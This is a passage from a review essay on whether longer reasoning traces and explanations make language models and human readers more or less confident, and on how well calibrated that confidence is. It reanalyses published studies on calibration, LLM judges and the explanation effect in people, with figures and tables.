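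However, the subset leaves out every error that deeper reasoning corrected. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong at low effort, with 80% confidence in each wrong answer. At high effort it corrects 10 of them and has 87% confidence in the other 30. Its confidence in the persistent errors has risen by 7 points, but if it has at least 80% confidence in its corrected answers, the total Brier penalty for these 40 questions has dropped from 25.6 to at most 23.1. A user might prefer the high-effort answers. The omission matters less on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose so little that there were few corrections to offset the extra confidence.

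A model may also give a different wrong answer each time to a question it keeps getting wrong, so some of the rise in confidence could come from switching to a more plausible guess. Mei and colleagues also don't report a ranking measure such as AUROC, so it's unclear whether confidence in right answers rose by as much.

The difference between the two models is hard to interpret. Claude may be more robust, as Mei and colleagues suggest, or it may have used less of its extra budget. They point out that people also tend to report more confidence when given more time to think, even if their answers don't change.

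### Predicting how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a much larger effect, though not in the model's confidence in its own answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with budgets from 0 to 24,576 reasoning tokens, and its overconfidence grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens.

The questions came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label their statements with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. The researchers hid the label, asked the model to predict it, and scored the four labels from 0 to 3. "Overconfidence" means the model's average prediction was higher than the scientists' average label. In a second test, which used classifications of how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, overconfidence grew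 from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens of reasoning.

A model can be overconfident in this sense but perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. If it predicts "high" for a statement the IPCC labeled "medium", that counts as overconfidence, even if the model would give its own prediction only a 40% chance of being right. The reverse is also possible. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, predicted the right label for only 41.1% of the climate statements, but its average error was almost exactly zero because its overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

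The results at larger budgets are also less uniform than the paper's conclusion that calibration "worsens with longer thinking budgets". The quoted rise to 21.3% covers less than 2% of the range of budgets. Accuracy over the whole range went down and then up again:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Climate labels predicted correctly | Out of 300 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 125 |
| 64 to 192 (best result) | 45.0% | 135 |
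| 768 | 35.7% | 107 |
| 24,576 | 41.7% | 125 |

On the climate statements, the model did exactly as well at the largest reasoning budget as with no reasoning. The early gain of ten statements could easily be noise, since the test used one model and 300 statements. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as reasoning was turned on, and was 62.2% at the largest budget.

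This experiment says little about whether a model overrates its own answers, but in one way it is closer to the human studies than the others are. The students in Carroll's experiment judged a claim that someone else had supplied, and so did Gemini. A model that reasons about why a climate statement might hold, and then judges the science to be more settled than it is, would be showing something much like the explanation effect. Testing this properly would need a comparison in which the model reasons about the opposite statement, which Lacombe and colleagues didn't include. (Giving the model a search tool improved its predictions far more than any reasoning budget did.)

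### Exploratory traces and tidy ones

Yoon and colleagues reached the most favorable conclusion about reasoning. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same base models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including all twelve on closed-book questions. Those questions came from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine and that have one clear answer.

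The closed-book results are more informative than the rest because reasoning barely helped accuracy there, and sometimes hurt it. The table shows the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second:

| Models | TriviaQA, ECE | NonambigQA, accuracy | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
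| GLM-4-32B → GLM-Z1-32B | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly than their ordinary versions but had a lower ECE. In an overconfident model, that can happen only if stated confidence falls. By the same calculation as for GPQA, it fell by roughly 7 to 13 points.

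An apparent copying error weakens the headline figure. The published results for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on are identical to three decimal places on all six question sets. Without the duplicate, the count would be 27 of 30. Qwen3 has its own results from a test in which models chose a phrase such as "highly likely" without seeing any numbers. Switching reasoning on cut its ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA while accuracy hardly changed, so the finding still holds within a single model with fixed parameters.

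The ECE result also depends on the question format. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of offering confidence bands, the reasoning models' ECE advantage on NonambigQA disappeared in three of four pairs of models. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, was still higher for the reasoning model in all four pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15, so the better ranking is a more robust result than the lower ECE.

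They also checked how stated confidence changes within a trace. They cut each trace after every tenth of its length, made the model answer immediately, and asked for its confidence. In one example, the question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point, but its confidence rose when the trace stated that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when Pericles came up as a possibility, and rose again after the model ruled him out.

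Over whole question sets, the reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on, but the ordinary models did not. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier score was best before any reasoning and worse by the end. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, going from no trace to a full one lowered ECE on NonambigQA from 0.359 to 0.195 and raised AUROC from 0.618 to 0.749. Its mean stated confidence must have dropped from about 82% to about 69%, whereas an explanation effect predicts a rise.

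The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so that alone doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. The reasoning models' traces include passages that go back over the first idea, raise doubts about it and try others. When the researchers removed those passages, most of the improvement in calibration disappeared. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when given three examples of such traces. With these examples, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126.

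Yoon and colleagues tested whether lengthening a finished trace would improve calibration further by appending "Wait", and found no reliable gain. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity. A model's calibration can improve a lot over the first few hundred tokens it spends expressing doubt, then little or not at all when it is made to continue. This makes the study much easier to reconcile with that of Mei and colleagues, who never tested a model without reasoning.

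### The same models on harder facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested one of the same pairs in *Thinking Out Loud* and got the opposite result. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B, with an ECE of 0.702 versus 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 versus 0.438 on FreshQA, a set of factual questions that includes some with false premises. The two models' AUROC on SimpleQA was practically the same, at 0.611 and 0.615.

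How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends mostly on how hard the questions are. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answers about 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA questions. When asked for a number, it stated about 91% confidence on TriviaQA, 86% on NonambigQA and 77% on SimpleQA. (These confidence figures are estimated from accuracy and expected calibration error, and the prompts differed between the studies.) Its confidence was about 14 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, while its accuracy was about 65 points lower. A model that rarely states low confidence can look well calibrated on trivia, where high confidence is usually about right, and still be badly overconfident about facts it never learned.

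The format probably contributed too. Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, and in the other study, asking for a bare number removed most of the ECE advantage on NonambigQA.

The reasoning model also attempted far more questions. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76. Zeng and colleagues reported accuracy and ECE separately for the questions that only the reasoning model attempted. Adding the two gives an estimate of how confident it was:

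| Reasoning model | Accuracy on newly attempted questions | ECE | Approximate stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.4% | 0.718 | 74% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 2.8% | 0.690 | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.7% | 0.717 | 75% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 3.2% | 0.653 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 0.371 | 49% |

When an ordinary model responded that it did not know the answer to a question, the smaller reasoning models almost always answered it wrongly, with a confidence of around 70%. That makes their confidence a very poor guide for a user deciding which answers to check.

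These extra answers only partly explain the higher ECE. On questions that both 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.5%), but the reasoning model's ECE was still about 5 points higher. Its stated confidence was therefore probably about 5 points higher too.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on hundreds of thousands of reasoning traces written by a stronger model, which may have taught it to always produce an answer. Skywork-OR1-32B, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B after further reinforcement learning, abstained even less often but was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was clearly better calibrated on SimpleQA than its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 compared with 0.515. Zeng and colleagues also cite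 OpenAI's own 2024 tests, in which the reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions. High confidence in unknown facts seems to be a weakness of small models trained to imitate long traces and may not apply to reasoning models in general.

### Long traces as a sign of doubt

In a different part of the same study, Zeng and colleagues let the models reason at any length on two sets of mostly science questions, then sorted the responses by length. Longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) stayed roughly constant up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. In DeepSeek-R1, confidence dropped more sharply with length, which kept its ECE low.

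Differences in question difficulty could explain both this finding and the link between long traces and errors. Confidence can therefore still rise when an experimenter increases the reasoning effort on a fixed question.

The length of a model's reasoning trace can serve as a confidence score. Devic and others, whose work Althoubi discusses, found that length becomes a useful score after a model has been trained to reason, and concluded that this training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness. Althoubi disagrees. On a set of mathematics problems, length separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in reasoning models (mean AUROC 0.872) and ordinary models (0.878), and the highest AUROC came from a model with no reasoning training. In Althoubi's account, the signal depends on having questions that produce traces of very different lengths.

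Devic and others also report a rank correlation above 0.8 between a trace's length and its number of highly uncertain words, where the model could easily have continued differently. Counting a few such words worked about as well as measuring length. So length seems to be a rough measure of how often the model was uncertain about what to write next.

Trace length is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right, however. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily, and on TriviaQA some of the variation reflected which model had written the trace. Althoubi found that length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 in all eight models when it was applied to a different kind of question from the one it was fitted on. A large reasoning budget should also weaken the signal, because the trace is then long whether or not the model was uncertain.

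### How wording and context change confidence

If hesitation matters more than length, removing hesitant words from the trace should change the model's stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues rewrote traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to remove phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", changing as little else as possible. The model became more overconfident, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on NonambigQA rose from 0.195 to 0.262. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.749 to 0.784.

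Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, ran seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They used regression to find which short word sequences in a trace, after common words were removed, predicted high confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option. In one model, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, and "really stuck" and "perhaps" with lower confidence. The first two contain "hmm" and "wait", which experimenters use to lengthen traces.

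To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five most confidence-raising ones and, separately, to use them. Avoiding them lowered ECE in six of the seven models. Using them lowered ECE in five of the seven, by their own figures, although they write that it made the models more overconfident. Phi-4 mini's ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.132 while its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 24.5%, so its average confidence can't have been above 38%. The instruction to use the phrases, which was meant to raise that model's confidence, must therefore have lowered it a great deal.

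The instruction to avoid the phrases also told the models that these phrases lead to overconfidence. Without that statement, the improvement shrank in most models. For Qwen2.5-72B, expected calibration error fell from 0.329 to 0.287, compared with 0.205 when the statement was included. Both instructions seem to have changed more than the wording, so the causal claim is weak, though the correlations may well be real.

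Across the seven models, they found no consistent relation between trace length and confidence, whether they measured confidence by answer-token probability or by asking the model to rate it from 1 to 10. The questions covered mathematics, science, reading comprehension and common sense, so results could differ for closed-book factual questions.

Irrelevant text can also shift stated confidence. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare in front of mathematics problems. The models wrote much shorter traces and checked their work less. The researchers then took traces that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished and asked for its confidence with and without the Shakespeare in front. The model gave the highest possible score to 62.0% of its traces without the added text, and to 90.4% of the same traces with about 16,000 tokens of it.

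The reasoning was identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, and stated confidence doesn't depend only on how the model evaluates its own reasoning. In the same experiments, shorter reasoning was associated with higher confidence, which is another reason to doubt any simple rule about length.

### Evidence from newer models

The four main studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. More recent work supports some of their findings but doesn't repeat the decisive comparisons.

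*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. On TriviaQA, the later ratings were hardly better calibrated than the earlier ones, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 they were slightly worse. On logic problems, Claude's calibration became substantially worse after solving. But in a sample of 200 wrong answers from several models and subjects, confidence generally fell from the first rating to the second, the opposite of what we would expect if working on a problem usually made models more confident in their errors. The two ratings don't measure quite the same thing, since the first is about whether the model will be able to solve the problem and the second is about whether a particular answer is right.

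*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, as Yoon and colleagues had also found. Reasoning models also used a finer scale, giving multiples of 5% in 61.1% of their ratings, compared with 91.4% for ordinary models. On a question set with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, consistent with the contrast between TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

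*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the closest thing to a recent test of reasoning effort, asked models to estimate numerical quantities and give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. No model's ranges contained it more than 44% of the time at any level of effort. More reasoning had no significant overall effect on the error of the estimates, though error rose in some models and fell in others. Non-reasoning models were about as overconfident, so reasoning doesn't seem to cause the overconfidence.

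### Where the studies agree

The table sets the main comparisons side by side:

| Study | What "longer" meant | Kind of confidence | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Higher effort, same questions | Stated | GPQA | Better calibrated, because accuracy rose |
| Mei and colleagues | Higher effort, same questions | Stated | SimpleQA | Worse calibrated |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Larger budget, same statements | Prediction of experts' labels | Climate and cancer | Predictions too confident, at small budgets |
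| Yoon and colleagues | Exploratory trace or a tidy one | Stated | TriviaQA, NonambigQA | Lower and better calibrated |
| Yoon and colleagues | Forced to continue with "Wait" | Stated | NonambigQA | No reliable gain |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning model or ordinary one | Stated | SimpleQA, FreshQA | Worse in small distilled models, better in DeepSeek-R1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Length the model chose | Stated | Mostly science | Lower |
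| Ozaki and colleagues | Length the model chose | Answer-token probability and self-rating | Multiple choice | No consistent relation |

Models that explore a question somewhat, rather than barely or not at all, tend to state lower and more informative confidence, at least on moderately difficult questions. Much longer reasoning can raise confidence again on questions the model keeps getting wrong. Both effects could occur in the same model. Considering a candidate answer, such as Pericles, and then rejecting it gives the model a reason for its confidence, but once it has no more candidates to consider, further text can only repeat earlier reasoning.

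That explanation is a guess, because no study in the table follows one model from no reasoning to its maximum reasoning budget on facts it can't recall. The evidence for the second half is also weak, because it comes from only two models from early 2025, and the change in one was only 2 points. A proper test would measure a model's stated confidence in the same wrong answer at each reasoning budget, and do the same for right answers.

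## What a reasoning trace does to the confidence of its readers

A person writing an explanation has to find the reasons that a reader is given. Writing and reading are harder to separate in a language model, because its own finished trace becomes part of its input like any other text. Showing the trace to an outside reader helps separate them. If that reader becomes as confident as the model that wrote the trace, the text alone may be enough to explain the model's confidence.

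### Models judging answers with and without the trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge whether another model's answers were correct. The judge saw the question and answer, either alone or with the full reasoning trace. It replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and it wrote no reasoning of its own.

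On 500 factual questions from a set called Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without the trace and 88.0% with it. The table, calculated from the study's figures, separates wrong answers from right ones. In each cell, the first number is without the trace and the second is with it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
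|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The trace made the three smaller judges accept far more wrong answers. GLM-4-Z1-32B, a reasoning model, accepted the fewest wrong answers of all ten judges when given only the answer, but it accepted three times as many with the trace.

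Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the trace to find errors. Claude's verdicts matched the truth 75.8% of the time without the trace and 84.0% with it. But rejecting every answer would have scored 76.8%, and Claude also rejected many right answers once it saw the trace. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 62 points to 48, while DeepSeek-V3.1's grew from 46 to 52. So these judges mainly became stricter, which raised their accuracy because most of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong.

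The judges were also much less strict when a better model wrote the traces. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly, and every judge accepted more of its wrong answers after reading its traces. GPT-4o accepted 17% of them without the trace and 87% with it. Claude's acceptance rate rose from 12% to 63%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rate when judging its own answers rose from 18% to 94%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong, though they didn't test this.

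There is some evidence against relying on reasoning beforehand to improve judges' verdicts, though it might help. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models weighing sources gave specious numbers about as much influence as plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off. However, they largely ignored sources whose methods were specious.

### The author compared with an outside reader

Tu and colleagues also had three models judge each answer immediately after writing it, then gave the same answers to a fresh copy of the model. This is the closest available comparison between author and reader:

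| Model | Answers correct | Accepted by the author | Accepted by a copy with the trace | Accepted by a copy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

In the two smaller models, a copy that only read the trace accepted almost exactly as many answers as the model that wrote it. Writing the trace seems to add nothing beyond reading it, which fits answer conditioning better than the idea that a model becomes attached to its own guess. The 32-billion-parameter model accepted most answers even without the trace, so its overconfidence must have another source.

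The totals could match even if verdicts on individual answers differed. The trace also had a much smaller effect here than in the main experiment, where Qwen3-8B's acceptance rose by 30 points, possibly because the prompt asked for the answer and the verdict together, so the model may have already written its doubts into the trace.

### What makes a trace persuasive

A trace can be coherent even when it starts from a mistake. When Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns" is, it placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a name and described her as a fan with a connection to the band. Each sentence follows naturally from the one before, and the weaker judges accepted the answer.

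Tu and colleagues tested how much this smoothness matters by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into the traces, including one about the Earth's orbit. Placing the sentences at the start of the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Placing them at the end lowered the rates only to 86.0% and 39.2%. Using false sentences at the start instead lowered Qwen3-8B's rate further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers than it did with the true ones.

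The judges respond to coherence, but that doesn't make them good at finding errors. When the trace opened with the irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers, although 44.8% of all the answers were right. Because the inserted sentences were all unrelated to the question, the experiment can't show whether a judge would notice a false detail that supports the answer.

*C2-Faith* (2026) examined what o4-mini wrote when it judged mathematical reasoning with a deliberately altered step. When the model missed the alteration, it tended to write that the step "directly follows". It did better on steps containing concrete mathematical objects, such as fractions and roots, than on steps made up of procedural words such as "substitute". A judge has even less to work through in a sentence about the year of an award.

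### People who receive an explanation

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, gave people ready-made explanations. In the first of five experiments, 130 people read five claims, including that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half of them also read an explanation of each claim. The Black Death explanation described uninfected people staying at home and the wealthy escaping to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 58.9% without an explanation and 70.0% with one.

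In the later experiments, a character in a dialogue made the claim. People who read the character's explanation also thought the character was a more reliable source, and this held when separate groups rated the claim and the speaker. The last experiment, with 959 people, varied whether the speaker was an expert. Average confidence in the claims was as follows:

| Speaker | Claim alone | Claim with explanation |
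|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% |

An explanation raised confidence about twice as much when it came from a non-expert as when it came from an expert, and people were almost as confident in a claim a non-expert explained as in one an expert made without giving reasons. This makes sense if an explanation works partly by showing that the speaker knows the subject, which people already assume of an expert. In the second experiment, the speaker's perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the explanation's effect on confidence. But that analysis can't rule out that people trusted the speaker because they found the claim convincing.

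So reading an explanation of a claim, like writing one, makes people believe the claim more. Tešić and Hahn note that their results closely match the ones Koehler reviewed, but they didn't have one group write explanations and another read them, so we can't tell whether writing or reading has the larger effect. They also used only explanations that people had rated as good in earlier research, and a poor one might lower confidence.

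### Longer explanations from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether the length of an explanation affects readers' confidence in the answer in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so these were justifications rather than reasoning traces.

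People who read the models' ordinary explanations barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

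People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than when it came with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But they didn't get any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. They didn't ignore the words altogether, though, since they responded strongly to "I am not sure".

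Newer studies only partly support a simple length effect. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing GPT-4's label and explanation. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's label agreed with the publisher's known leaning, and the odds that they changed their decision were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead found that people caught errors in GPT-5's output most often at medium length (54%, versus 25% for short outputs and 31% for long ones). That study had only 24 participants and seven flawed outputs, so the result for each length rests on two or three questions, and some errors may just have been easier to spot.

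Adding an explanation doesn't always raise people's confidence or accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was practically the same with and without an explanation, at 5.7 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was about the same (48.8%) after they saw the explanation.

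Only one of these human studies used real reasoning traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
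| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their claim that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by only 4 percentage points.

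More worryingly, finding a trace helpful was a poor sign that its answer was right. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't. But they judged a smaller share correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

### When a trace is a good reason to believe its answer

It can be reasonable for a reader to trust an answer more after reading a convincing trace. By Bayes' rule, how much more depends on how many times as often the model writes convincing traces for right answers as for wrong ones. Suppose a reader gives an answer a 25% chance of being right. If the model writes a convincing trace for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, seeing one triples the odds, and the reader should now be 50% confident. If the model writes one for 90% of both, the reader should stay at 25%.

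In mathematics the first case is more likely, because it is hard to reach a wrong answer when every step is valid. A reader who checks every step therefore has good evidence about the answer. But weak judges often don't check. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers without the trace and 84% with it.

A flawed trace is weaker evidence against an answer than it may seem. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and Iyer (2026) trained models on artificial school mathematics in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. A judge that rejects every answer with a flawed trace will therefore reject some correct answers, as Claude may have done on Natural Questions.

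Closed-book facts are closer to the second case. If a colleague says that a CV lists a fellowship in 2005, they have probably seen the CV, so the detail is good evidence. The CV entry that gpt-oss-20b invented for John Mylopoulos is not good evidence, because the model could have produced the same sentence about 2004. Tešić and Hahn discuss a similar case in people, where irrelevant neuroscience makes bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. They suggest that the neuroscience may make the source look like an expert. An invented CV entry could impress a reader in the same way.

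People can catch invented details when they have something to compare them with. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's reasoning about it. When the reasoning included a made-up detail, 66% reported an error, compared with 16% when the reasoning was sound. Only 39% noticed when the reasoning left out an important step. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. People who ask closed-book questions usually have no picture or document to check against, so they would probably catch fewer inventions.

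A model that conditions on its own trace processes the text as an outside reader would, but it has no evidence beyond what it had as the author. Recalling a related fact that it had stored can still justify more confidence. But if the model made up the CV entry because it had already guessed 2005, treating the entry as support for 2005 counts the same guess twice.

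## Considering alternatives, in people and in models

A model that argues for only one answer can easily end up using its own guess as evidence. The obvious fix is to make it argue for another answer too. Psychologists tried this on people decades before reasoning models, and it is their main remedy for the explanation effect. It often works, but mostly when the alternative is believable.

### Reasons for and against an answer

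Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for reasons for the answer they favor and neglect reasons against it. They tested this with two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The 73 paid volunteers first answered ten questions in the ordinary way, picking an option and stating a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right.

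For ten more questions, the volunteers had to fill in a table before they chose. It had four cells, for reasons in favor of each option and reasons against each option. They rated the strength of every reason from 1 to 7 and spent about three minutes on each question. These are the results for the 68 volunteers who used the scales properly:

| Measure | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
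|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Squared calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

(The squared calibration error is like ECE, except that it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers before averaging.)

Koriat and colleagues considered the calibration after people listed reasons to be among the best they had ever seen. Overconfidence dropped by 6.3 points, but only 2.3 of those points came from lower confidence. The other 4.0 came from an increase in correct answers, which was not statistically significant on its own. If that increase was real, much of the benefit came from people searching their memory harder and choosing better, which can't help someone who never learned the fact.

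A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which kind of reason mattered. The volunteers answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 on which they chose an option, wrote one or two reasons, and only then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and the last wrote one of each. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary questions and the second is for questions with reasons:

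| Reasons written | Share correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration improved by a statistically significant amount only in the group that wrote contradicting reasons, and the researchers conclude that people need such reasons. The table supports that conclusion less firmly than it first appears, because the group that wrote one reason of each kind had nearly the same results. Squared calibration error fell by 0.006 and mean confidence by 0.9 points in both groups. The researchers had expected one reason of each kind to work and were puzzled when it didn't.

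Volunteers also found it hard to argue against themselves. Eleven of the 66 people in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The table omits them, but the improvement was still significant when they were included. When people wrote one reason of each kind, the contradicting reason was seldom independent of the supporting one and sometimes just qualified it.

Writing a supporting reason had no effect, which seems to conflict with the explanation effect. The researchers argue that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge an answer they have chosen. In the experiments on elections and psychiatric patients, someone else supplied the claim, so participants had no such reasons in mind until they explained it. A model that has settled on its own guess is more like the volunteers in this study, who had chosen their own answers. Further supporting sentences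 might then add little to its confidence, because most of the overconfidence would have arisen when it settled on the guess.

In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for it, but not with the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or the first reason against the chosen one (−0.02). So people wrote down the contrary evidence and became slightly less confident overall, but they ignored it when deciding which answers deserved more confidence than others. Lowering confidence equally on every answer can improve calibration but not AUROC.

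### Explaining a second outcome

The phrase "considering the opposite" comes from a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston. As Hirt and Markman summarize it, warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased didn't help, and their judgments improved only when they were explicitly told to consider alternatives. Just telling a model to be objective might fail too.

Hirt and Markman wanted to know whether the alternative has to be the opposite. In their first study, they analyzed data from 307 students who read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. On a test of attitudes to risk, each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the material showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why a positive relationship might exist, some a negative one, and some why there might be none. Others explained one of these and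 then a second. All of them then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none:

| Relationship explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (math problems instead) | 8.2 |
| Negative only | 5.9 |
| None only | 8.1 |
| Positive only | 10.1 |
| Any two of the three | 8.2 to 8.9 |

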